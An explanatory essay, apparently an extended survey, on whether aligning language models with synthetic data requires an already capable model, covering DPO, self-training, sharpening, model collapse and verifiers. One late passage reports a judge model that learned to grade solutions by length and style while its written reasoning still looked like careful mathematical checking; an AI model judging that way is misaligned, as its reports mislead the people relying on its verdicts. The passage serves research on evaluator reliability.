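# Does alignment with synthetic data need an already capable model? Self-generated data, distillation and learning from demonstrations

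## The claim and the training methods it compares

Developers first train a large language model on a vast body of text to predict which word is likely to come next. They then train it to behave as people want, such as by answering questions, declining some requests and writing in a certain style. This later stage, called alignment training, needs its own data, and at first people wrote most of it. OpenAI's InstructGPT, released in 2022, learned to follow instructions from about 10,000 examples, mostly written by people. Tülu 3, an open training recipe from 2024, used about a million examples for the same purpose, mostly written by other language models (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Data produced by an automated process, usually a language model, is called synthetic. Critics doubt that synthetic data can teach a model anything that none of the models involved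 could already do.

Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, a Stanford-led group, state the doubt briefly in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (2024, revised for ICLR 2025). The paper presents DITTO, which adapts a model to one person's writing from fewer than ten examples. The group writes that, unlike methods that generate synthetic data, theirs can start from a model that does not yet perform well at the task. For contrast, they cite *RLAIF vs. RLHF* by Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), who replaced human judges with a language model.

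Taken literally, the claim is only that one method does not need a model that already performs well, which implies that certain other methods do. It does not imply that synthetic data fail whenever a model is weak, and it does not specify which model must perform well, or at what. In the cited work, the judge was usually much larger than the model being trained, though gains also appeared when the two were the same. The judge had to pick the better of two texts, which is a different task from writing a good one.

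A stronger claim often travels with the modest one: synthetic data can improve a model only at tasks that it, or the model supplying the data, already performs well. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, come close to it with a mathematical argument. Let $X$ stand for the task, including whatever makes an answer to it correct, and $Z_t$ for the model's parameters after round $t$ of training. The mutual information $I(X;Z_t)$ measures how much the parameters reveal about the task. If the model trains on its own output and on nothing else, the new parameters depend on the task only through the old ones, and a standard theorem, the data processing inequality, gives

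$$I(X;Z_{t+1}) \le I(X;Z_t).$$

In a closed loop, no number of rounds can add information about the task. An outside signal $S$, such as a program test, a fixed rubric or a separate teacher model, raises the ceiling to $I(X;Z_t)+I(X;S\mid Z_t)$, where the second term is the information the signal adds to what the parameters already hold. With a good enough signal, the model could therefore improve even at a task it does badly.

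Even in a closed loop, training can improve a model's performance without adding information. The model's parameters may hold what a task requires while its usual answers make poor use of it, and training can correct those answers. In *On-Policy Self-Training*, Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026) gave a small Google model, Gemma 4 E2B, only the names of topics such as "Abstract Algebra". The model wrote its own questions and answers, filtered them and trained on what remained. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, rose by 10.2 points. The researchers attribute the gain to latent capabilities that training can amplify. This explanation is compatible with the inequality, but it is hard to reconcile with the further statement by Li and colleagues that synthetic data help "only when the generation-training loop is information-open", unless a list of topic names counts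 as an outside signal, though a very weak one.

Some of the disagreement is about the word "synthetic". Li and colleagues apply it to any supervision from an automated pipeline, including answers that a model wrote and a program then checked. A survey, *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), uses "synthetic generation" for data that a model produces from its own parameters. The strong claim is at least plausible for this narrower kind of data, but it is too strong for the broader kind, because a proof checker does not share the weaknesses of the model whose proofs it checks. According to *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), the practical question is when a model's own checking is enough and when costly outside supervision is worth having.

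### Three abilities behind one word

Suppose a model must write emails in one person's style. Shaikh and colleagues gave 16 people tasks of this sort, and one participant had to write to a friend about a recent film. OpenAI's GPT-4 supplied a draft that opened with good wishes, called *Inception* a mind-bending thriller and praised the acting. The participant discarded it and wrote a breathless, slangy message about *Tenet*, which they had watched three times without understanding the plot. GPT-4 could write an email, but on its own it did not write one in this person's style. Whether it was "able to do the task" depends on which of three abilities we mean.

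One is the ability to produce a good answer at least sometimes. Suppose that one draft in a thousand sounds like the participant. The model performs badly by any ordinary standard, but there is about a 63% chance that at least one of a thousand independent drafts will be good enough. A method that can find that draft can use it for training. Performing well is a much stricter condition than sometimes succeeding, and people often confuse the two when they argue about synthetic data.

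Telling good answers from bad is a separate ability. The participant has it without effort. A judge model may have a sound idea of a good email in general and still prefer the polite paragraph about *Inception*, in which case training on its verdicts moves the emails away from the wanted style. Nor can perfect recognition make up for a lack of good candidates: if every draft on offer is stiff and formal, choosing the less stiff one tells the model little about how the participant writes. (Something like this seems to have happened when one of the DITTO authors ranked 500 pairs of a model's own drafts and the training still did not reach that author's style.)

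Another kind of capability is the ability to follow instructions and learn from somebody else's answer. A model shown the message about *Tenet* must apply its style to an email about a recipe, which takes grammar, some knowledge of cooking and an understanding of the request. It doesn't need to have written an email in that style before. Shaikh and colleagues suspect that their own method requires general instruction-following as a "starting point". The modest claim therefore describes a method that requires general skills but not skill at the particular task.

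### Base models, policies and fine-tuning

A base model has learned only to predict text. In an example from Lambert, a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy, because questions often come in lists. An instruction-tuned model, which has had further training on requests and their answers, replies that the capital is Paris.

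In either case the model assigns a probability to every possible response. Researchers write $\pi(y\mid x)$ for the probability of response $y$ given prompt $x$ and call the whole distribution the policy. In reinforcement learning, where the term comes from, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, which here are responses. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it.

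Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, is the simplest way to change a policy. It takes a prompt with a wanted response $y^*$ and adjusts the parameters to reduce

$$-\log \pi(y^*\mid x),$$

which makes that response more probable, token by token. When a person or another expert source has written, edited or chosen the response, it is a demonstration. But SFT can use a model's text just as readily, and the formula is the same. It rewards resemblance to the example and contains no explicit comparison with a worse response. With only four emails to learn from, a model may come to reproduce those four emails and little else.

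### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A preference pair supplies the missing comparison by giving one prompt and two responses, a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$. For the email task, the responses might be two drafts by the model, with the participant marking which one is better.

To turn such choices into a training target, researchers commonly assume that each response has a reward $r(x,y)$, a number for its quality, and that a larger difference in reward makes the choice more predictable. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the usual form of this assumption, the probability that $y_w$ wins is $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal rewards give an even chance, and a lead of 2 gives the better response an 88% chance. The model then trains toward high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from a fixed starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

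$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The expectation is over prompts and the model's responses to them. The second term is the KL divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over those responses. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The coefficient $\beta$ sets its weight. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023): a learned reward is accurate only near the kind of text it was fitted on, and without the penalty a model may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

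This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Prior ability enters here in plain view, because the reward multiplies a probability that the starting model already assigned. If the slangy message is a million times less probable than the stock draft, it needs a lead in reward of about $13.8\beta$ (that is, $\beta\ln 10^6$) merely to draw level. A response whose starting probability is zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

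Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches the same solution without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to express the reward through the policy, $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$, and put this into the Bradley-Terry model. Only the difference between two rewards matters there, so the awkward term $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that ordinary gradient descent can reduce. With $\Delta(y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the change that training has made to a response's log-probability, it is

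$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big].$$

The term $\Delta(y_w)$ measures how far training has raised the winner's probability above its starting value, and $\Delta(y_l)$ does the same for the loser. Before training, both are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If $\beta=0.1$ and training multiplies the winner's probability by $e^5$, roughly 148, and divides the loser's by the same factor, the expression inside $\sigma$ becomes 1 and the loss falls to about 0.31. The pair's weight in further updates also falls, from 0.5 to 0.27, so pairs still in the wrong order count for more.

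Because the DPO loss depends only on the gap, it can fall while both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected response's probability falls faster. Lambert describes this as a common outcome, and one proposed consequence is that probability moves to responses that weren't in any pair. A lower loss therefore doesn't prove that the model has become more likely to write the preferred email.

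### Who supplies the data, and how many

The SFT and DPO formulas are the same no matter who wrote or ranked the responses. Whoever assembles the data chooses the writers and rankers, and the required abilities depend on that choice.

| Training data | In the email task | Abilities required |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | A few emails that the person wrote or edited, each with its request | The person produces; the model must be able to learn from the examples |
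| Self-generated responses | The model's own drafts, kept if they pass a check for style | The model must sometimes produce a good draft; the check must recognise it |
| Distilled responses | Emails by a stronger model that has seen some of the person's writing | The stronger model produces; the weaker one must be able to learn |
| Pairs with a human ranking | Two model drafts, of which the person picks one | The person recognises; the drafts must differ in a way that matters |
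| Pairs with a model's ranking | Two model drafts, of which a judge model picks one | The judge must recognise this person's style |
| Pairs with a demonstration as winner | The person's email set above a draft by the model | The person produces; the model must be able to learn, and its draft need only be worse |

Self-generated data come from the same model that then trains on them, while distilled data come from another model, the teacher, which is typically stronger than the student. Under the strong claim, the limit would be the learner's own ability with self-generated data but the teacher's with distilled data, so a distilled student might start out quite poor at the task. Many datasets mix the two. For example, a model may write both drafts in a pair while a larger one ranks them, and Lee and colleagues remark that fitting a reward model to such rankings is itself a form of distillation.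 Lambert judges that models of the GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama 2 generation were not reliable enough to write or supervise training data, and that synthetic data became so useful only with models of GPT-4's class. This is a practitioner's reading of the field's history, and it applies more to the teacher than to the student.

The other difference is quantity. Shaikh and colleagues used seven texts per author in their benchmark tests and four emails per person in their user study. They say fine-tuning usually takes around a thousand examples, and preference training takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of comparisons. Few people would write a thousand emails to train an assistant for personal use. However, the small numbers cover only the demonstrations people wrote, and DITTO builds a much larger set of pairs from them.

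A method that needs little data may still depend on what the model can already do. *LIMA* (2023), which used 1,000 curated prompts and responses, proposed that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use. If so, human examples draw out abilities the model already has, much as self-generated data would. Lambert rejects this as a general account because base models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems learn to reason at length and then score higher on a broad set of reasoning tests. The account is most plausible for style, though, and writing an email in a particular person's voice is mostly a matter of style. Success at that task would support the modest claim about DITTO, but it would not show that a few demonstrations could teach a model mathematics it cannot do.

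## What a model can gain by selecting among its own answers

The data processing inequality implies that a model trained only on its own output cannot gain new information about a task. Random sampling makes the outputs more varied, but it adds no information about the task because the random numbers are unrelated to it. If performance depended only on information, self-training would at best leave it unchanged.

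Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept the inequality but argue that self-training can make a model's "hidden knowledge" easier to reach. For comparison, the printed clues in a Sudoku determine its solution, so the solution adds no information, but having it saves the work of filling in the grid. Similarly, computing the probability of a given response from a language model is easy, but finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no known method does it efficiently for every model and prompt.

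Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, question whether Shannon's measure of information suits the problem, because it assumes an observer with unlimited computation. AlphaZero learned chess from the rules and from games against itself. The rules fit in a short program, so by Shannon's measure it learned almost nothing, although its parameters hold megabytes of usable strategy. The researchers propose instead to measure how much structure a learner with limited computation can extract from data. In one experiment, they trained language models to predict the state of a row of cells after 48 updates by a simple fixed rule. Under one rule the models soon learned everything there was to learn, under another they made no progress, and under a third they kept improving as training continued. Computation alone can therefore produce something worth learning, but whether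 it does depends heavily on the computation. The measure also doesn't show whether the structure helps with a particular task. AlphaZero's training included a test of that, because the rules of chess determine who wins.

*Data Curation Through the Lens of Spectral Dynamics* (2025) sets a stricter limit, under which self-generated data can reweight or sharpen the features a model already computes but cannot add new ones. The argument assumes the features are fixed and defines their range over every possible input. Human-written text would fall inside that range too, so the result depends little on who wrote the data.

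### Generate, score and retrain

Most self-training methods follow the same loop. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a judge scores them, and training moves the model toward the answers with high scores. The judge may be the same model under a different prompt. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, describe the loop in a way that separates the judge's contribution from the effects of training. Let $f$ be the model that writes the answers and $J(f)$ their average true quality, which an experimenter can measure but the loop itself never sees. The judge $g$ gives each answer a score $\hat u_g(x,y)$, and a function $w$ turns the score into a weight. Reweighting the model's answers gives a new distribution,

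$$f[w(\hat u_g)](y\mid x)\ \propto\ f(y\mid x)\,w(\hat u_g(x,y)).$$

Rejection sampling gives an answer a weight of 1 if its score is above some threshold and 0 otherwise. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the weight is $\exp(\hat u_g/\beta)$, the same factor that multiplied the starting policy in the solution from which DPO is derived.

The generation-verification gap is the improvement in average quality that this reweighting brings, before any training:

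$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g)=J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big)-J(f).$$

For a single prompt, the gap equals $\mathrm{Cov}(w,u)/\mathbb{E}[w]$, where $w$ is the judge's weight on an answer, $u$ is the answer's true quality, and the covariance and mean are taken over the model's own answers. The gap is positive exactly when the judge's weights and true quality are positively correlated.

Song and colleagues list three conditions for improvement. The model's answers must vary in quality, since a model that always gives the same answer leaves nothing to choose from. The judge's scores must carry information about that quality. And the retrained model must come close to the reweighted distribution, so that their average qualities differ by at most a small amount $\varepsilon_{\text{update}}$. When the last condition holds, it follows directly that

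$$J(f_{t+1})-J(f_t)\ \ge\ \mathrm{gap}(f_t,g)-\varepsilon_{\text{update}}.$$

If reweighting would raise accuracy by 13 points and imperfect imitation can lower it by up to 2, then by the inequality, training raises accuracy by at least 11 points. The actual gain can be larger for reasons unrelated to selection. In some of the group's experiments, accuracy after one round was higher than the gap predicted because the model had learned to put its answers in the format the test required. The group therefore measures a model's ability to improve itself by the gap rather than by the change in test scores.

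### A numerical example

Suppose a model is right 20% of the time and writes 1,000 answers. A judge accepts a share $\varphi$ of the right answers and a share $\psi$ of the wrong ones.

| Right answers in 1,000 | Judge accepts, of right | Judge accepts, of wrong | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Share right among kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80% | 40% | 160 | 320 | 33% |
| 200 | 60% | 60% | 120 | 480 | 20% |
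| 200 | 50% | 60% | 100 | 480 | 17% |
| 0 | 80% | 40% | 0 | 400 | 0% |

The judge in the top row is poor, since it rejects a fifth of the right answers and two thirds of the answers it accepts are wrong. It still raises the share of right answers from 20% to 33%, because it is twice as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. A judge equally likely to accept either only reduces the amount of data, and one slightly more likely to accept wrong answers makes the data worse. If the model never produces a right answer, even a perfect judge can't improve the data.

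Selection multiplies the odds that an answer is right by $\varphi/\psi$, which here is 2. An accuracy of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, which selection raises to 1 to 2. Only the ratio matters for quality, so a judge that accepted 8% of right answers and 4% of wrong ones would yield equally accurate data, but a tenth as much of it.

Accuracy would reach 80% after four rounds if the ratio stayed at 2 and training reproduced the kept data exactly, but there is no reason to expect the ratio to stay at 2. If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same answer, then after one round the model produces only answers that the judge accepts, right or wrong, and the next round filters nothing out. Song and colleagues found that the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds.

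A model with 20% accuracy can gain from selection only if it answers some questions correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. Suppose instead that it is always right on a fifth of the questions and never right on the rest. The judge from the top row would again produce data that are 33% right, because it would keep a larger share of the answers to the easy questions. But the model would have no question with both right and wrong answers to choose between, so training on the selected data would leave its accuracy at 20%.

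A model may be unable to pick out correct answers even when it generates them. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, trained a small transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) to compute the eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices, a task whose answers are easy to check. They counted an answer as correct if it fell within 1% of the true values. When the model chose the likeliest token at each step, it was right 20.2% of the time. When it kept 50 candidate answers per matrix, a correct one was among them 60.4% of the time. But when it chose the candidate to which it assigned the highest probability, its accuracy was 19.2%, no better than when it produced a single answer.

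### Sharpening and coverage

In the best-developed theory of self-improvement, Huang and colleagues have a model score each response by the log-probability it assigns to that response, $\log\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)$. Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before self-training, which may already follow instructions. They call training toward high-scoring responses "sharpening".

Selection can help even though a model already produces its probable responses more often than its improbable ones. Its most probable long answer may still have a very small probability, and writing token by token can miss it. Suppose a model begins an answer with "So" 60% of the time and with "Let" 40% of the time. The most likely continuation has a 30% chance after "So" and a 90% chance after "Let". The most probable answer beginning with "So" then has probability 0.18, against 0.36 for the one beginning with "Let".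 Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, starts with "So" and never reaches the more probable answer. Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding always finds a unique top answer once its probability exceeds one half, so sharpening need not raise that probability much further.

How hard sharpening is depends on how often the model already produces its top answer $y^*(x)$. The coverage coefficient measures this:

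$$C_{\text{cov}}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right].$$

The coefficient is the average number of samples needed to get the top answer. A few prompts on which that answer is rare can dominate the average. If the top answer has probability 1/2 on 99 prompts and 1/100,000 on another, the coefficient is about 1,000.

Huang and colleagues prove that no method based on sampling can escape this cost in general. They consider algorithms that may only draw responses from the model and read off their probabilities. Let $\Pi$ be the set of models under consideration, $C$ a limit on their coverage coefficients (up to a constant factor), and $\epsilon$ the share of prompts on which the algorithm may fail. For some such sets, in which every prompt has a unique top answer, any algorithm that succeeds for all the models must draw at least on the order of

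$$\frac{C\,\log|\Pi|}{\epsilon^2\,(1+\log(C/\epsilon))}$$

responses, where success means giving the top answer a probability above one half. This is a worst-case result, and a particular model may be easier.

A simple procedure nearly attains the bound. It draws $N$ responses to each prompt, keeps the one most probable under the model, and fine-tunes on the kept responses. $N$ must grow in proportion to $C_{\text{cov}}/\epsilon$. The proof assumes realizability, which here means that some model in $\Pi$ can reproduce the distribution of the kept responses exactly. A variant based on DPO needs only two responses per prompt but rests on stronger assumptions: the top answer must be more probable than every other answer by a fixed margin, $\Pi$ must contain the ideal result of the training, and no model in $\Pi$ may depart too far from the responses that the base model covers.

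Exploration can reduce the need for coverage. The group analyses an algorithm called XPO, which adds a bonus for trying responses that the current model would seldom produce. A different coefficient replaces $C_{\text{cov}}$ in determining how many samples XPO needs. This coefficient is small when the learner can infer a lot about some responses from its experience with others. For a simple class of models in which $d$ numbers describe each response, the required sample grows polynomially with $d$, while the coverage coefficient can grow exponentially. The guarantee again assumes a margin and realizability, along with a limit on how improbable any response may be. It also requires a way to score any response that exploration produces. That is easy when the score is the model's own log-probability, which one can compute for any text, but a judge of one person's emails might be quite unreliable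 on drafts unlike any it has seen.

These theorems all concern the model's most probable answer, which need not be correct. Huang and colleagues give some empirical evidence that it tends to be. In every combination of model and task they tested, picking the most probable of up to 50 responses beat taking a single random one, and correct responses tended to have higher probabilities than incorrect ones. Fine-tuning Microsoft's Phi3.5-Mini on its own most probable responses raised its accuracy, relative to greedy decoding, by 19% on MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, but by less than 2% on the easier word problems of GSM8K. The researchers trained only on combinations that had already done well without training, and reported the best checkpoint of each run, so these figures show that sharpening can work but are weak evidence of how often it will. Drawing more samples sometimes lowered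 accuracy, either because the model was weak and its probabilities were a poor guide to correctness, or because the most probable responses were short and skipped the reasoning.

Sharpening would make the personal emails from the previous section worse. With the KL penalty at $\beta=1$, it ideally produces probabilities proportional to the square of the starting ones. If the slangy message about *Tenet* was a million times less probable than the stock draft, it would become a trillion times less probable. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) relates this kind of distribution to reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Recent analyses of that setting also find that probability concentrates on solutions the base model already supported.

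Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, ask whether repetition can make up for a poor start. They write $\kappa_0$ for the coverage coefficient of the initial model and first show that a single round on $n$ examples can fail on a share of prompts of order $\sqrt{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|/n}$. Over $T$ rounds, they bound the share of prompts on which the model gives its top answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the bound is

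$$\frac{A+B_T}{\gamma\,\delta\sqrt n},\qquad A=c^{-1/2},\qquad B_T=q^{\,T-1}\sqrt{\kappa_0},\qquad q=(1+\sqrt{nc})^{-1/2},$$

where $\gamma$ is a margin between the top answer and its nearest rival. The term with $\kappa_0$ shrinks exponentially as rounds go by, and the group concludes that self-rewarding overcomes a poor start. The conclusion is stronger than the bound supports. They define $c$ as the lowest probability that the model gives its top answer on any prompt in any round, including the starting round. It follows that $1/c$ is at least $\kappa_0$, so $A$ is never smaller than $\sqrt{\kappa_0}$, however many rounds there are. Besides, the theorem is about the final model's confidence in its own final favourite. A model that had become certain of a wrong answer would satisfy it.

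In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) offer a different reason why a model might improve without feedback. They argue that successful methods search for a set of answers to many questions that predict one another well. They prove that this search, when it starts from a pretrained model, optimises a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. Agreement among answers gives more information than the probability of each answer alone, but it also comes from the model, and a set of answers can agree and still be wrong.

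### Model collapse and its remedies

If nobody scores the answers and the model trains on a random sample of its own output, the training changes nothing on average, because every answer has the same weight. But a finite sample can miss rare answers. If one email in a thousand is slangy, a sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none. A model that fits such a sample closely will write even fewer slangy emails, and once it stops writing them, later samples can't bring them back. The model also learns from its own errors as if they were facts. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse, although Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* that the term has no agreed formal definition. Their definition requires the long-run error to exceed the initial error.

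The mathematics is clearest in linear regression, where the model is a list of coefficients estimated from noisy data. In each round, the current estimate generates new data, and a new estimate fitted to that data replaces it. Yi and colleagues point out that without selection, the new estimate equals the old one plus noise. Increasing the sample size each round can keep the total noise bounded, but nothing moves the estimate toward the true coefficients.

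Keeping real data in the training set can prevent model collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) distinguishes between replacing the old data in each round and adding synthetic data to a growing pool that still includes the real data. Collapse no longer occurred when the data accumulated. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), stability depends on how good the initial model is, what proportion of real data remains and how the sample grows, and even accumulation needs some regularity conditions. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a contrary finding by Dohmatob and colleagues that collapse persists when real and synthetic data are mixed. Part of this disagreement may be about what counts as collapse, since an error can stay bounded and still be larger than it would have been without the synthetic data.

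Keeping real data limits the damage, but verification can make the model's own output useful. In the analysis by Yi and colleagues, a verifier accepts or rejects each generated example based on an assumed range for the true coefficients, which may be wrong. Filtering reduces the random error in the next estimate but adds the verifier's bias, so a single round helps when that bias is small enough. Over many rounds with growing samples, the estimate converges to the centre of the assumed range. It therefore reaches the true coefficients if the verifier is unbiased, while a slightly biased verifier brings early gains that level off or reverse. The proof assumes a linear model and synthetic inputs that lie along fixed perpendicular directions.

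The group saw a similar pattern in two experiments with neural networks. They trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its own images that a separate network rated most realistic. On a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, the best generator scored 21.17, close to the 17.56 for one trained on 60,000 real images. Unfiltered retraining made the generator much worse. However, the strongest filter had learned from the 60,000 real images, so it gave the generator information that the 500 digits did not contain. In the other experiment, a small language model wrote news summaries and trained on those closest to human-written references. Its scores rose for several rounds and then levelled off, while unfiltered training left them about where they had started.

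A stricter verifier is not always better. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, study linear regression with a verifier that measures exactly how far each generated answer is from the truth and accepts those within a tolerance $\delta$. If the model's answers vary little, the accepted ones come mostly from cases in which it was already nearly right, so training on them improves it little. With more random variation, the accepted answers spread evenly around the truth, regardless of the model's initial estimates. In this regime, when training updates all the coefficients, halving the tolerance cuts the error inherited from the initial model roughly sixteenfold in one round, and further rounds keep shrinking it geometrically. However, a tighter tolerance leaves fewer examples to train on. When training can update only some of the coefficients,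 tightening the tolerance first lowers the error and then raises it. These results assume normally distributed inputs and noise, and enough accepted examples. They also make precise the first condition of Song and colleagues, that a model's answers must vary.

For questions with only two possible answers, Feng and colleagues find a sharp threshold. Let $p$ be the share of synthetic labels that are wrong, and let the verifier accept right and wrong labels at rates $\varphi$ and $\psi$ as before. With unlimited data, a linear classifier trained on the accepted labels becomes perfect if

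$$p<p_\star=\frac{1}{1+\psi/\varphi}$$

and perfectly wrong if $p$ is above $p_\star$. The threshold is the point at which half of the accepted labels are right, because in this setting the classifier ends up following the majority. The analysis assumes that the verifier treats each example independently and both classes alike, and that the inputs are high-dimensional and well behaved (two overlapping Gaussian clouds, for instance). Applied to the numerical example, it gives a harsher verdict than the simple average did. The judge in the top row has a threshold of two thirds, while 80% of the model's answers are wrong. Selection raises the share of right labels to 33%, but the classifier still learns the opposite of the truth.

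Feng and colleagues also warn against choosing a verifier by its general strength. When Llama 2 wrote news summaries, selecting among them with the newer and stronger Llama 3 led to worse results than selecting with Llama 2 itself.

### What an outside signal has to supply

Li and colleagues' criterion, that the loop needs an outside signal with information of its own, can be applied to all these cases. The digit filter meets it because the filter had been trained on thousands of images that were not in the generator's training data. Meeting the criterion does not ensure a gain. On its own, it would be little more than advice to use a verifier, but Li and colleagues also examine which properties of the signal matter.

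Selection can become unstable when the judge is trained on its own verdicts. Li and colleagues trained a judge to infer from a conversation the criteria for a good reply and then check replies against them. They repeatedly retrained it on its own verdicts, without a fixed standard to compare them with. The judge accepted fewer of the same replies in every round, until it rejected almost all of them, though each critique looked reasonable when read alone.

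It also matters whether a judge's errors are random or systematic. The group had another judge score 1,000 replies sixteen times each, and only 24% received the same verdict on every point all sixteen times. Reinforcement learning with this judge still worked, which the group attributes to random errors cancelling out over many updates. Systematic errors accumulate instead. In a separate case, the correct solutions in a judge's training data all came from one family of models, which wrote at length, and the incorrect ones from another, which wrote tersely. The judge learned to judge solutions by length and style, though its written reasoning still looked like a careful check of the mathematics.

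Li and colleagues also argue that a model learns more efficiently from a coarse signal, such as "acceptable or not", than from a single reference answer. If 1,000 different answers would be equally good, learning whether an output is acceptable can yield up to one bit of information, whereas learning whether it matches one particular reference yields only about 0.011 bits. They describe the framework as mainly qualitative and do not predict how many examples a method will need. The comparison also understates what a model can learn from demonstrations, because fine-tuning shows it the whole reference answer instead of telling it whether its own attempt matched. In addition, judging an output yields a full bit only when about half of the model's outputs are acceptable. It yields about 0.011 bits on average if one output in a thousand is acceptable and nothing if none are, whereas a demonstration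 provides an acceptable answer in both cases.

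## How capable a model must be before self-training helps

In theory, a model can gain from judging its own answers if it is more likely to accept right answers than wrong ones. This condition does not depend directly on the model's size or starting accuracy, but both could matter a great deal in practice, because a model that cannot solve a problem may also struggle to recognise a correct solution. Researchers have tested this on school mathematics, trivia, logic puzzles and short stories, and have not found a single level of ability at which self-training begins to work.

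### Models grading their own mathematics

Song and colleagues made the broadest set of measurements. On GSM8K they tested 21 base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters (0.5B to 72B). They chose base models because some instruction-tuned models have already been trained with a form of self-improvement. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and then judged each answer once. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures describe systems far less capable than current ones.

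The group compared several ways of judging answers. In the multiple-choice version, an answer's score was the probability the model gave to "Correct" rather than "Incorrect". In another, the model wrote a short justification, then a verdict or a score from 1 to 10. In a third, the model compared answers two at a time in a knockout tournament.

The gains were modest. Llama-2 70B answered 48.4% of the questions correctly, and keeping only answers with a written score of at least 8 raised accuracy by 3.4 points. The same filter raised the stronger Qwen-2 72B's accuracy by 2.1 points, from 81.7%.

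Song and colleagues conclude that small models cannot improve themselves. They report that the gap was zero or negative under nearly all methods for Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B. Their detailed GSM8K results support this only for Qwen-1.5 0.5B. The gaps for the other two models were mostly positive, although all were below one point with written judgments or tournaments. Keeping only the answers to which Qwen-2 0.5B gave the highest probability of "Correct" raised its accuracy by 3 to 5 points.

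Larger models did not always improve either. Qwen-1.5 14B was right 63.9% of the time, but whether it improved depended on how it was asked for a judgment. The same multiple-choice filter lowered its accuracy by 2 to 6 points, while a written verdict raised it by 1.8. Combining two methods sometimes helped more than using either alone. Qwen-2 1.5B gained 5.3 points from multiple choice, 2.8 from written scores, and 7.7 when an answer had to pass both.

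The group found a clearer relation with size when they measured each gain against the room left for improvement. Let $a(x)$ be a model's accuracy on question $x$ and $a'(x)$ its accuracy after selection. The relative gap is

$$\mathrm{gap}_{\mathrm{rel}}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{a'(x)-a(x)}{1-a(x)}\right].$$

The relative gap measures improvement as a share of the remaining errors. Going from 80% to 82% on a question removes a tenth of the errors, while going from 20% to 22% removes a fortieth. With written scores, the relative gap grew roughly in line with the logarithm of pretraining compute. In the Qwen-2 family, it rose from 1.6% at 0.5B to 10.0% at 1.5B and 14.3% at 72B. The plain gap showed no such trend, at 2.8 points for the 1.5B model and 2.1 for the 72B model.

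The trend has exceptions even among base models (Qwen-1.5 7B had a smaller relative gap than the 4B model). It also disappeared in two of the three instruction-tuned families tested, which limits what we can infer from it about later experiments, many of which start from instruction-tuned models.

To separate the roles of writer and judge, Song and colleagues had some models judge other models' answers. The gap grew as the judge became larger and the writer stayed the same. It shrank when only the writer became larger, because a better model's mistakes are harder to detect. When a model judges itself, the writer and judge grow together, which may be why the plain gap stayed about the same across sizes. A smaller judge did not always help a larger writer.

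### Facts and Sudoku

Selection can help only if the model draws on something in judging an answer that it didn't use in writing it. Song and colleagues doubted that this happens with trivia, since a model has either learned a fact or not. They tested this on 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a set of queries with short factual answers. The Qwen-2 models got between 6.5% and 41.5% right, and the gap was less than one point at every size.

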